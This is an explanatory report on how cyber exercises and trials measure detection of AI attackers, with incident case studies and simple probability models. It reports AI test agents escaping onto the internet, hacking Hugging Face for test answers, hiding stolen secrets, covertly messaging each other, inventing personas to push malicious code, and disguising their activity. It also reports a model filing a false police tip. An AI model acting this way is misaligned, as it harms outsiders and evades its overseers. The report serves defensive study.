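Trials on real networks may offer better evidence because those networks have working security staff. The largest published trial of this kind is Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. AI agents and ten human professionals looked for vulnerabilities in the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other AI agents, up to eight of which work at once. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. It ran on models from 2025, which were far weaker than either Astra model.

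The university's rules required intrusion detection, EDR software and central logging on systems of moderate or high risk. The IT staff knew about the test, and they manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been stopped. While the agents were running, one IT staff member watched the logs and infrastructure for problems, and a researcher watched each agent's actions and could end the session.

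Advance notice therefore had the opposite effect to the one it has in exercises, where defenders who recognise the red team cut it off. Here, the software flagged some actions, and a person looked at them but let them continue. The arrangement was a sensible precaution on a network that students and researchers depended on, but it means that ARTEMIS's second place measures what an agent can find when nobody stops it. Lin and colleagues list the absence of authentic defensive conditions among the study's limitations.

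The test was probably easy to recognize as well. The participants worked from virtual machines supplied by the university, and the AI agents used the same kind. Staff who knew those machines' addresses could pick out the test in the logs, as some military defenders could. This arrangement carries a small risk, because staff who spend several days approving suspicious activity might also approve a real intruder's.

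The scoring gave the attackers no reason to be discreet. Participants earned points for the technical complexity and severity of each vulnerability, and lost none for setting off alerts. ARTEMIS also sent an agent to probe a target as soon as a scan turned up something interesting, often while other agents were probing elsewhere. This is an efficient way to find vulnerabilities, but a SOC that was trying to stop the probes might easily notice several coming from one machine at the same time.

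Other rules made the attackers less visible. They could not lock accounts, cause outages or send phishing emails, which might have led users to complain to IT. But participants had up to ten hours of active work over four days, whereas most professional tests last one or two weeks. A patient attacker could have spread the same probes over a month, triggering far fewer alerts per day.

It would be useful to know how many flagged actions staff approved in a trial like this. The count would show how often the existing defences would have interrupted the agent if staff had followed their normal procedure, which would separate the software's performance from the staff's decisions. It wouldn't show whether an analyst who didn't know about the test would have handled each flag correctly.

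AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller test in which the institute's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. One model found a five-step chain that let such a user reach other people's work and data without any action by the victims. The search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain.

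The copy had the same detection systems as the working platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, namely unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials.

Both products monitored the same attacker on the same network, so vigilance does not explain the difference between them. Analysts' expectations could have mattered only in an organisation with the advanced product, because only that product gave them something to examine.

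This result is still likely to be better than the same system would achieve on a busy day. The copy had no production users or real data, so there was little ordinary traffic to obscure anything unexpected. On the working platform, a researcher with a broken script might also try repeatedly to take on the wrong credentials, and an analyst would have to distinguish that from an attack. AISI's own security staff took part in the exercise, so the alerts would hardly have surprised them.

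### AI agents as defenders

Researchers who can't find human defenders for a trial can use AI ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender was either a second copy of Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own machines. Either defender could change passwords, add firewall rules, stop programs and isolate machines.

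On two commercial ranges of the kind that military and government clients use, the results were:

| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took | Length of trial | Attacker detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min | – |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | about 2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | about 20 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | None | 16 | about 48 h over several sessions | – |
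| Two linked organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | no detection from SIEM alerts on the attacker's actual route |

The main result is that defenders reduced attacker success to 0–55% of its level without a defender. On the company network, the attacker took 11 machines without a defender and 6 (55%) against Claude Opus 4.6, a 45% reduction.

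That range also leaves out the defenders' worst results. alias2-mini made no difference to the number of machines taken on the company network. In shorter trials on simpler networks, where the attacker looked for hidden pieces of text called flags, a single defender guarding one machine achieved little. On a small network, the attacker found four of six flags, down from all six with no defender. On a network of 30 machines, it found between 18 and 21, compared with 20 with no defender. It went around the guarded machine because others had the same weakness.

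A defender in control of every machine, or a separate defender on each one, reduced the flags to zero on both of the simpler networks, more through prevention than detection. On the larger network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse connections before the attacker had established itself, which made every server unreachable. A real company that did this would stop the intruder but also halt most of its own business. The range had no business to interrupt, so the response counted as a complete success in the trial.

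Claude Opus 4.6, defending the network of two linked organisations, detected the attacker. The attacker's scans reached the mail servers, and the defender found 4,157 alerts in the SIEM within 32 minutes. Over the next 16 minutes it blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers, and the attacker tried for the remaining six hours to get round the block without success. The Illinois SOC later averaged 25,000 alerts a day, or about 560 in 32 minutes, nearly all of them unrelated to a successful attack. If most of the 4,157 alerts came from the attacker's scanning, they were much easier to interpret than the SOC's.

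alias2-mini recorded the same zero on that network for entirely different reasons. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect, and it watched the internal network while the attack took place on the outward-facing one. Strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-ins, which were there before the trial began, did most of the work of keeping the attacker out. A table that reported only machines taken would credit this defender with a success that mostly belonged to whoever had set the passwords.

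Fast detection did not guarantee success either. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took two hours. (These rounded times give a sixfold difference, but the paper reports a tenfold one.) alias2-mini then left the important passwords unchanged, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. Claude Opus 4.6 had changed the administrators' passwords, which slowed the attack considerably, but it had forgotten to change the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker signed in there and found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands.

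Each combination of defender and network on the two commercial ranges ran only once. Language models can act very differently from one run to the next, so the detection times are best read as examples of what can happen. A second run on the company network might well have reversed the order of the two defenders' detection times.

### A prompt as a warning

A defender agent instructed to find and stop an intruder is forewarned, much as a blue team is in an exercise. It learns from its prompt what people learn from an announcement, that somebody may be attacking the network now and that dealing with them is the job. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender on the two commercial ranges also started 30 minutes before the attacker, which the paper describes as common practice. The defender had maps of the network, a list of the machines to protect and administrator passwords for all of them.

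Some of these advantages are realistic. A competent company has maps of its own network and passwords for its own machines, while an intruder has to discover both. The timing is much less realistic. The paper calls the half-hour critical to the defender's success on the linked organisations, because the new firewall rules were in place when the first scans arrived. A real SOC has had years to prepare, but it has no particular reason to tighten its firewalls in the half-hour before an attack.

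The defender agents also had a single task and little to lose from a false alarm, so it made sense for them to set a low criterion and block almost anything odd. An AI system doing triage in a working SOC may instead be told to sort thousands of alerts and avoid troubling people with harmless ones, so the same model might reasonably close an alert there that it would act on in a trial.

How far instructions shift a model's judgement in this way is an open question. Boredom and some other human causes of the vigilance gap should not apply to models. But a model can only estimate how likely an attack is from its instructions and the data it sees, and in these trials both pointed strongly to an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared trials with a defender to trials without one, so its results can't separate the value of having an AI defender from the value of telling it to expect an intruder.

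An organisation could also try running an AI defender all year under a standing warning of attack. On the simpler networks, an hour of Claude Opus 4.6 with control of every machine cost between $1.31 and $2.81. At that rate, a year would cost roughly $11,000 to $25,000, less than the salary of one analyst in many countries. The obstacle is false alarms, as it was for the analyst in the earlier worked example. An agent with the power to close firewalls could do expensive damage each time it raised one. None of these trials measured this damage, because their networks had no ordinary staff trying to work.

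### Contests and exercises with people

People have defended against AI attackers at competitions, including the US student contest in March 2026, where a red-team member brought a group of attack agents. The students knew to expect attacks, as any exercise team does, but many were probably less skilled than professional analysts. A low detection rate would therefore not necessarily be a better guide to detection in a company's SOC than a high one.

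The account of that contest comes from the attacking side. A red team knows what its agents broke into and when it lost access, but it knows much less about what the students noticed. A student team might see an intrusion and leave it for an hour while repairing a more valuable service, or might remove an intruder by accident when restarting a machine. Counting detections would require comparing the agents' logs with what the defenders wrote down at the time, as the military assessors described in the previous section do.

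NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, which included AI agents in 2026, has a similar limitation because it trains attackers. Defenders in such an exercise are there partly to give the attackers practice, and how often they catch AI agents depends on how hard the organisers want to make the attackers' task. The exercise therefore isn't a good source for a detection rate, however capable its defenders are.

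AI has also been used on the defending side in exercises and contests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites work on using language models to automate parts of a blue team's job in Locked Shields. It also cites a study in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time in small contests, with no statistically significant difference between their performance in the two roles. Teams that combine people and AI will make future results harder to interpret. If a person and an AI assistant catch an intruder together, the expectation of an attack could have influenced either of them, or only the instructions the person gave the assistant.

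Very few trials have put an AI attacker in front of human defenders who were free to stop it. The people at the university had agreed to let the attack continue. The study with five human participants, mentioned in the first section, used an automated attacker, and five people are too few to give a reliable detection rate. None of the trials described here tested an AI attacker against a working SOC whose staff had not been told about the test, so the only evidence on unsuspecting defenders comes from intrusions that were not set up to test them.

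Published descriptions of what defenders expected are also rare. Lin and colleagues described their defenders' expectations in a single sentence, which changes the meaning of their whole result. Trial reports could easily include whether the defenders knew the date, the attacker's addresses, the likely target and the fact that the attacker was an AI. Without these details, a detection rate of, say, 60% for AI intrusions could come from an alert team with mediocre tools or an unsuspecting team with excellent ones.

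## AI intrusions that defenders were not expecting

Between September 2025 and November 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations, or misused their websites, and the organisations had no warning. Some of the agents worked for spies or criminals, while others were taking part in tests and went beyond what the testers intended. Six of these incidents have enough public detail to show at least part of who noticed, what gave the agents away and how long discovery took. The detail ranges from a minute-by-minute log for one incident to little more than a date for another.

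### A weekend at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents went on to run their own code on 41 servers and download four private code repositories. Their last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself at some point before that last action, so at most 58 hours after the first leak.

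Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI triage with the discovery. Language models sort the records from the company's security tools, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in. According to noze's summary, the company's later and more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), says that several tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the triage system connected the signals only near the end.

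The attack was noisy, and investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, more than 11,500 of them from the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts could previously wait. The Illinois SOC also made its fewest discoveries on Sundays. In both places the software was working over the weekend, and the most likely weakness was getting a person to look.

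After Hugging Face discovered the intruder, its AI analysis agents worked through the attack log in hours, where people would usually have needed days. But the first commercial models it tried refused to help, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face discovered this problem during a real emergency, whereas a blue team would normally test its tools before an exercise begins.

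### Three alerts at OpenAI

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that an internal OpenAI team saw agents in the same testing programme leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission about a month before the first security alert. The agents left their messages on a server meant to supply them with software, and on 26 June they took control of it.

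A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until they overloaded it and it crashed late on 4 July. The crash led to a second alert, and this time the responders recognised a takeover and disconnected the server the same day, about nine days after the agents first gained control.

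The first two steps in detection worked on 27 June, and the third partly worked. The responders knew what was causing the alert, but because it was a test, they had a reason to treat it as tolerable. Knowing about a test can make suspicious activity easier to excuse, as with the hired testers' scans in Illinois.

Even after the crash, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, because the information had not reached them. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day and broke into Hugging Face three days later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

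The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The monitoring tool had detected unusual activity involving access permissions. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37 UTC. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. The alert was good, but responders acted on it too late to prevent this damage.

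On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them. This was a full week after the attack ended, although OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing.

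OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment when it already understood the attack, and an alert would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the test. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This lowers the responders' criterion for intervening, but it also interrupts more harmless work.

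Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The evaluation organisation METR independently reviewed the incident, but it focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation process, so it did not check how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts (METR, 2026).

### Tests that reached strangers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

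Before the quick reaction, the agents had acted against real people and organisations for about three days, starting on Saturday 25 July, without anyone noticing. One agent's use of Tor exposed the whole group. AISI then searched all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says the alert came from general security monitoring and that a system built to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

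AISI's staff knew that a hacking test was running and had deliberately given the agents internet access, but they did not expect the agents to attack outsiders. The outsiders had no warning, yet a maintainer of the open-source project stopped the most serious attempt. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it, even though the agent had invented several people to argue for it. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened the code only inside an isolated environment. AISI concluded that the margin in several cases was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

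The maintainer's success is weak evidence of how well a SOC would do. On a project like this, somebody has to read and approve a change before it goes in, so malicious code can't succeed by sitting unread in a queue. In a SOC, however, an intruder benefits if nobody opens the alert.

Anthropic reported more such behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

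In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though some of that time may have been spent on reporting. The tip misused a public form and involved no break-in, so it would not necessarily have triggered a security alert, and it presumably looked to the police like any other worthless tip. Anthropic was much better placed to trace it, but only if someone examined what the model had done.

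### Intrusions that investigators found

Anthropic's monitoring of its customers also exposed the first large AI-run espionage campaign on record. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that the company detected it in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. AI agents did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic made the campaign public in November.

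*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains that the attackers' requests reached Anthropic as thousands of small tasks, each of which could have come from somebody checking their own systems. The attack became visible only when the tasks were viewed in sequence, which showed them covering more of a target and reaching deeper into it. Irregular argues that the targets faced the same difficulty, because each command resembled something an engineer might run on any working day. Irregular infers this from Anthropic's description and offers no logs from the targets to support it. Some targets may have noticed the intruders before Anthropic did.

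Google's investigators also found their case from the attackers' side. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that studied newly published software fixes, worked out what they had repaired, and attacked websites that had not yet installed them, with no person involved at any stage. Google identified the kind of victim from stolen data on a server the attackers used, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

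The attackers' tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces, which should have made the intrusions easier for a SOC to catch. But Otto does not report that any of the French sites noticed, or how long the attackers had been inside. A small media company may have nobody reading its logs, in which case the traces would only help later investigators.

Outsiders revealed other intrusions too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a compromise of Mexican government and water utilities, carried out with OpenAI and Anthropic models, that researchers discovered in February 2026. OpenAI's agents also used third parties' accounts and services while breaking into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to notify the owners of affected services directly, so some owners probably first learned of this from OpenAI.

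eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) describes an intrusion that the intruders announced themselves. The security startup Cathedral said in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

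The 12-hour figure measures how fast the agents got in, and it is unclear whether Anthropic noticed them before Cathedral made contact. Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion sounds. If Cathedral published a log of its agents' actions and Anthropic published its alerts and responses, the two records together would be close to a covert test of an AI attacker against a working security team.

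### The incidents side by side

OpenAI's own network has a separate row because its staff faced different alerts from Hugging Face's.

| Incident | Expected? | Who discovered it | Time to discovery | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | Anthropic, the AI developer | Unknown | Whether any target noticed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | The target | At most 58 hours from the first leak | When the team first recognised the attack |
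| OpenAI's network, June 2026 | Staff knew of the test but not the takeover | OpenAI, as both developer and target | A day to the first alert, nine to recognition | Whether an outside review would agree |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Staff knew of the test but not the attacks on outsiders | AISI, though a maintainer stopped the main attempt | About three days | Whether earlier tests had similar cases |
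| False police tip, July 2026 | No | Anthropic, the AI developer | Up to two months | How much of the delay was reporting |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Cathedral, the intruder, made it public | Unknown | Whether Anthropic noticed first |
| Automated attack, November 2026 | No | Google, an outside investigator | Unknown | Whether any victim noticed |

People outside the target often discovered these incidents. Hugging Face is the only clear case in which a security team with no connection to the attacking agents found them in its own systems. A developer or an outside investigator exposed the espionage campaign, the police tip and the attacks on the French websites. AISI discovered its agents' behaviour because they were running on its machines. The maintainer who stopped the main attempt was reviewing code, not watching for intruders.

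The incidents also show that alerts can exist for some time before anybody stops the attack. This happened at Hugging Face and OpenAI, both technology companies with modern monitoring. A smaller organisation would probably have had fewer useful alerts and fewer people to read them. The delays are consistent with a vigilance gap, but they can't be used to measure it because nobody knows how quickly the same teams would have reacted with a warning.

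### Why they give no detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many AI intrusions took place, but the public record contains only those that somebody discovered and then chose or had to disclose. Like dwell-time figures, it leaves out intruders who are still hidden, which makes defenders look better than they are. It also usually leaves out attacks that a SOC blocked within hours, because there is little to announce, and this makes defenders look worse than they are.

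The public record is weak evidence of how often targets detect intrusions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are 100 intrusions and ten become public, eight through outside investigators and two through the targets. If targets publish one in every 20 intrusions they notice, they noticed 40, a detection rate of 40%. If they publish half, they noticed four, a rate of 4%. In both cases, the public sees the same ten incidents, most of them disclosed by outsiders.

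Disclosures also tend to cluster. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. The news may have led companies to search their records, or put more pressure on them to publish what they already knew. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. The cluster of incidents in summer 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI intrusions became more common that summer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers lack the empirical evidence to judge the threat, and that getting it requires better detection.

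Developers are prominent in the record partly because a company that runs a model on its own servers can study the requests an attacker makes, whereas the victim sees only the traces that reach its network. Developers lose that advantage if the attacker runs a downloadable model on private machines. The system Google found already combined leading models with locally run ones. Irregular notes that attackers can also divide the work among several AI companies, so that each sees only harmless-looking fragments. If more attackers do this, fewer discoveries will come from developers, and victims will depend more on their own SOCs and on investigators like Google's.

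The accidental cases are an uncertain guide to deliberate attacks. OpenAI's and AISI's agents were trying to complete a task, and nobody had told them to steal anything or stay hidden. A spy's agent would presumably take more care and would probably be harder to catch, but how much harder is unknown. Even the accidental intruders were not completely open. OpenAI's agents encoded the secrets they took, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of those secrets, according to noze. When somebody publicly questioned the AISI agent's proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

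OpenAI's alerts come closest to a before-and-after comparison of the same defenders. On 27 June the staff let the test continue. On 19 July, after dealing with a takeover of the same server and hearing about the attack on Hugging Face, they began stopping the tests within hours. Greater suspicion may explain the change, but the activity on 19 July was also more alarming, and a team that was not expecting an intrusion might have stopped it too.

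## When a trial overstates detection and when it understates it

Expecting an attack helps exercise defenders, but they often work on a network they have never seen, with incomplete tools, against far more attacks than a company would face in the same time. With enough of these handicaps, their detection rate in a trial could be lower than it would be at work.

### Strange networks and crowded schedules

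Exercise defenders have little of the local knowledge that routine analysts build up over the years. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, 2017) describes Cyber Czech, a one-day exercise for about 50 people. Its six blue teams play emergency crews who have to recover compromised networks. They get a map, passwords and several hours to look around before the attacks begin. The red team then exploits, in a fixed order, weaknesses that the organisers left in the network.

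The five human defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* had even less to work with. Each two-hour attack began half an hour after the researchers had restored the network from a saved copy, so the defenders had little recent activity to compare with anything odd. They had one dashboard and a web form with two commands, which shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They couldn't reset a password or ask an employee about a strange sign-in. The attacker started from a machine that had no monitoring software and that the defenders could neither see nor disconnect, so they could contain the attacker but never remove it. Because the attacker started inside the network, the defenders also had no chance to notice the break-in.

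In larger exercises, teams can bring more tools, but these don't always work. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) draws on seven interviews with members of four of the 18 blue teams in Locked Shields 2024. The interviews took place about nine months after the exercise, so the accounts may be incomplete. All four teams put EDR software on their machines. One found that its tools slowed the network down and produced information that was hard to combine. Another couldn't install its monitoring software properly because the virtual machines lacked computing power. A misunderstanding also kept that team from running a script against attacks on users' machines, and it lost points in the first phase. A SOC with years to test its tools should have fewer such failures.

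The number of attacks can also overwhelm a team. The Spanish Defence Staff (2026) described Locked Shields 2026 as a test against thousands of simultaneous attacks. According to Pihelgas, 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks in the two-day rehearsal, or roughly 375 per team. AWS, which hosted more than half of the exercise's virtual machines, puts the number of attacks in the main event at more than 8,000. If the rehearsal ran for ten hours a day, each team faced a new attack about every three minutes, while also writing situation reports and dealing with the media. A team that misses 40 of 375 attacks because it is busy with the others might have caught all 40 if each had come alone.

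### Security products that act on their own

Many trials also leave out the automated response that real companies have. Research ranges often use open-source monitoring tools, which follow rules written by an operator. Leading commercial products can also respond to attacks without such rules. According to Microsoft's documentation, one such product contains the affected machine and user accounts as soon as it detects a "human-operated" attack. The industry uses that term for an intruder who moves through a network step by step, so an AI agent would presumably trigger the same response.

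In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested AI agents that choose security settings. The tests ran on an eight-machine practice network with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that combines EDR with other monitoring. An automated attack tool called NodeZero repeatedly attacked the network. In early runs, Defender contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move between machines. It acted so early that several consecutive runs produced almost no results.

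The trial itself was partly the cause. Alerts had accumulated from earlier runs, so Defender rated the machines as high-risk and intervened sooner in the next attack. The leftover alerts affected the software much as announcing an exercise affects a blue team. Prinos and Brush therefore began clearing alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting risk ratings between runs.

Defender's behaviour kept changing during the nine-day study. A run on 18 May produced 111 containment events and a run on 20 May produced 991, although the researchers had not changed any of Defender's settings. New kinds of containment action also appeared in the logs. After the researchers introduced a more thorough clean-up, two later starting runs produced 2 and 71 events, but another run still reached 926. Anyone who tested one AI attacker on 18 May and another on 20 May could have mistaken this drift for a difference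 between the attackers.

Where Defender contained anything, it contained essentially only the account from which the attacker started, and not the administrator account or several others that the attacker used. Each blocked action by the contained account could add to the count of containment events, so a ninefold rise in that count does not mean that Defender detected nine times as many attacks. The logs are also a poor source for detection times, because Defender reports some kinds of block only once an hour for each program. Prinos and Brush work for the company that makes NodeZero, and they tested one product on one small network, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such products stop attacks in general. They do show that a product's automatic response can decide a trial's result before any person is involved.

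A range without automatic response tends to understate what a company with a good security product would stop, while a range that runs successive attacks on the same machines without clearing the alerts tends to overstate it.

### Why the handicaps may not cancel the advantage

Preparation makes up for some of a blue team's unfamiliarity with the network. The Locked Shields teams that Tammsoo studied used the days before the exercise to look for weaknesses, and some planned the first half-hour in detail. One team blocked outgoing traffic from many machines, which stopped malicious programs from contacting the attackers. Few companies could do that without cutting off their own staff. Exercise networks are also small enough to learn quickly. The whole Cyber Czech network, including the attackers' part and those of all six blue teams, had about 110 machines.

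Attackers in an exercise also have to hurry, which makes them easier to notice. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that military exercises usually centre on highly disruptive attacks within a short period, whereas many real campaigns consist of linked operations over several years. Disruptive attacks, such as shutting down a power station, are hard to miss. AI attackers can be careless even without a deadline. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) gave AI agents hacking tasks without telling them to be discreet, and a panel of AI judges found avoidable traces in 189 of 527 successful runs. The share differed greatly between models, so the choice of model alone can make a blue team look better or worse at detection.

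A third reply is that commercial products protect a company only if it sets them up well. The Bank of England (2025) published the combined findings from CBEST, a scheme run by UK regulators that imitates real attacks on banks, insurers and other financial firms. Regulation Tomorrow's summary lists poorly tuned monitoring among the weaknesses, and ISMS.online's *UK Financial Services Firms Are Still Failing the Basics, the BoE Warns* adds "poorly tuned" EDR and traffic checks that let attackers hide among legitimate connections. Detection is probably worse elsewhere, because regulators watch these firms closely and most of the firms have more money for security than an ordinary company.

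Prinos and Brush explain that Microsoft advises customers to tune a new blocking rule by running it for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. If a company never completes this step, the rule keeps recording activity without blocking it. Microsoft also warns that a company's own program for keeping employees' accounts active could reactivate an account that its security product had just disabled.

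Finally, a cyber range with no simulated users overstates how well automated defence performs. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, adding simulated users roughly doubled the rate of false alerts. When the attacker took a direct route to its target, it also raised the combined total of damage from the attack and disruption from the automated defenders' own responses by between 80% and 109%.

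Overload is most likely to outweigh the defenders' extra vigilance in a very large exercise like Locked Shields, where a team may be handling dozens of attacks at once. In a trial of one AI agent against one team, the defenders can give the intruder their full attention, so the trial is more likely to overstate routine detection. The size of the overstatement depends on the attack.

### How many alerts the attack sets off

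The following calculations start from the analyst in the earlier worked example, who recognised 93% of attack alerts in an exercise and 49% in routine conditions. All of these are invented figures, and so are the others below unless they come from a named test. If an intrusion sets off k alerts and the analyst recognises each with probability h, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one recognised) = 1 − (1 − h)^k

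| Alerts from the intrusion | Exercise | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 49% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% |

(The routine column uses 48.6%, the figure before rounding.)

When an attacker sets off five alerts, detection rates in exercises and routine operations differ by only about four percentage points, so a trial with a noisy attacker would be a fairly good guide to routine detection. When the attacker sets off a single alert, the difference is more than ten times as large. But the ratio of misses increases with the number of alerts. Routine analysts miss about eight times as many one-alert intrusions as exercise analysts do, and more than 400 times as many three-alert intrusions. As alerts increase, the vigilance gap therefore appears to shrink if a report subtracts the rates and to grow if it divides the miss rates.

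These figures assume that somebody reads every alert. If the routine team opens only half of them, its chances fall to 24% for one alert, 57% for three and 75% for five.

They also assume that each alert gets a fresh look, which is unlikely when one analyst handles them all. Suppose that in 40% of intrusions the analyst decides early on that the account's owner is travelling, and closes every later alert for the same reason. In the other 60%, the analyst judges each alert afresh and recognises 81% of them. The average chance of recognising a single alert is still 49%, but the chance of catching the intrusion never exceeds 60%, however many alerts it sets off. This limit doesn't apply to the exercise team if it judges each alert afresh. A change of shift could help the routine team, because a new analyst may question an explanation that the previous one accepted.

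### How much the software stops

Now suppose that the attack sets off one alert, but that security software stops a share a of attacks before anyone needs to act. The total share stopped is:

a + (1 − a) × h

If the software stops half of all attacks in both settings, the total detection rates are about 97% in the exercise and 74% in routine conditions. Automation halves the vigilance gap because people's expectations affect only the attacks that the software lets through.

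The real reduction is probably smaller. Software tends to stop the more obvious attacks, which people would also recognise most easily. If the software stops half of all attacks, and analysts catch 80% of the rest in an exercise but only 20% in routine conditions, the totals are 90% and 60%. The software may also be weaker in the working company than on the range, for example because staff have added exclusions over the years. If it stops only a third of attacks there and the original recognition rates apply, the routine total falls to 66%.

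A trial without automatic response can overstate or understate how well a company would do against real attacks. In this example, the exercise team would catch 93% of attacks. A company whose software stops half of them, and whose analysts catch 49% of the rest, would stop or catch only 74%. The software would have to stop about 87% of attacks to make up for the routine analysts' lower alertness. If the exercise team had caught only 60%, perhaps because the network was unfamiliar, the trial would have understated the same company's performance.

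### How long the attack takes

Recognising an attack is useful only if the team responds before the attacker finishes. A simple model assumes that a team is equally likely to respond in any given hour, however long it has already been waiting. If the average response time is m hours and the attack takes t hours, then:

P(response in time) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

The fastest AI run on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range took about 5.3 hours. If defenders took an average of one hour to interrupt an attack in an exercise and 12 hours in routine conditions, the exercise team would interrupt an attack of that length 99.5% of the time and the routine team 36% of the time.

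| Length of attack | Exercise | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 38% | 4% |
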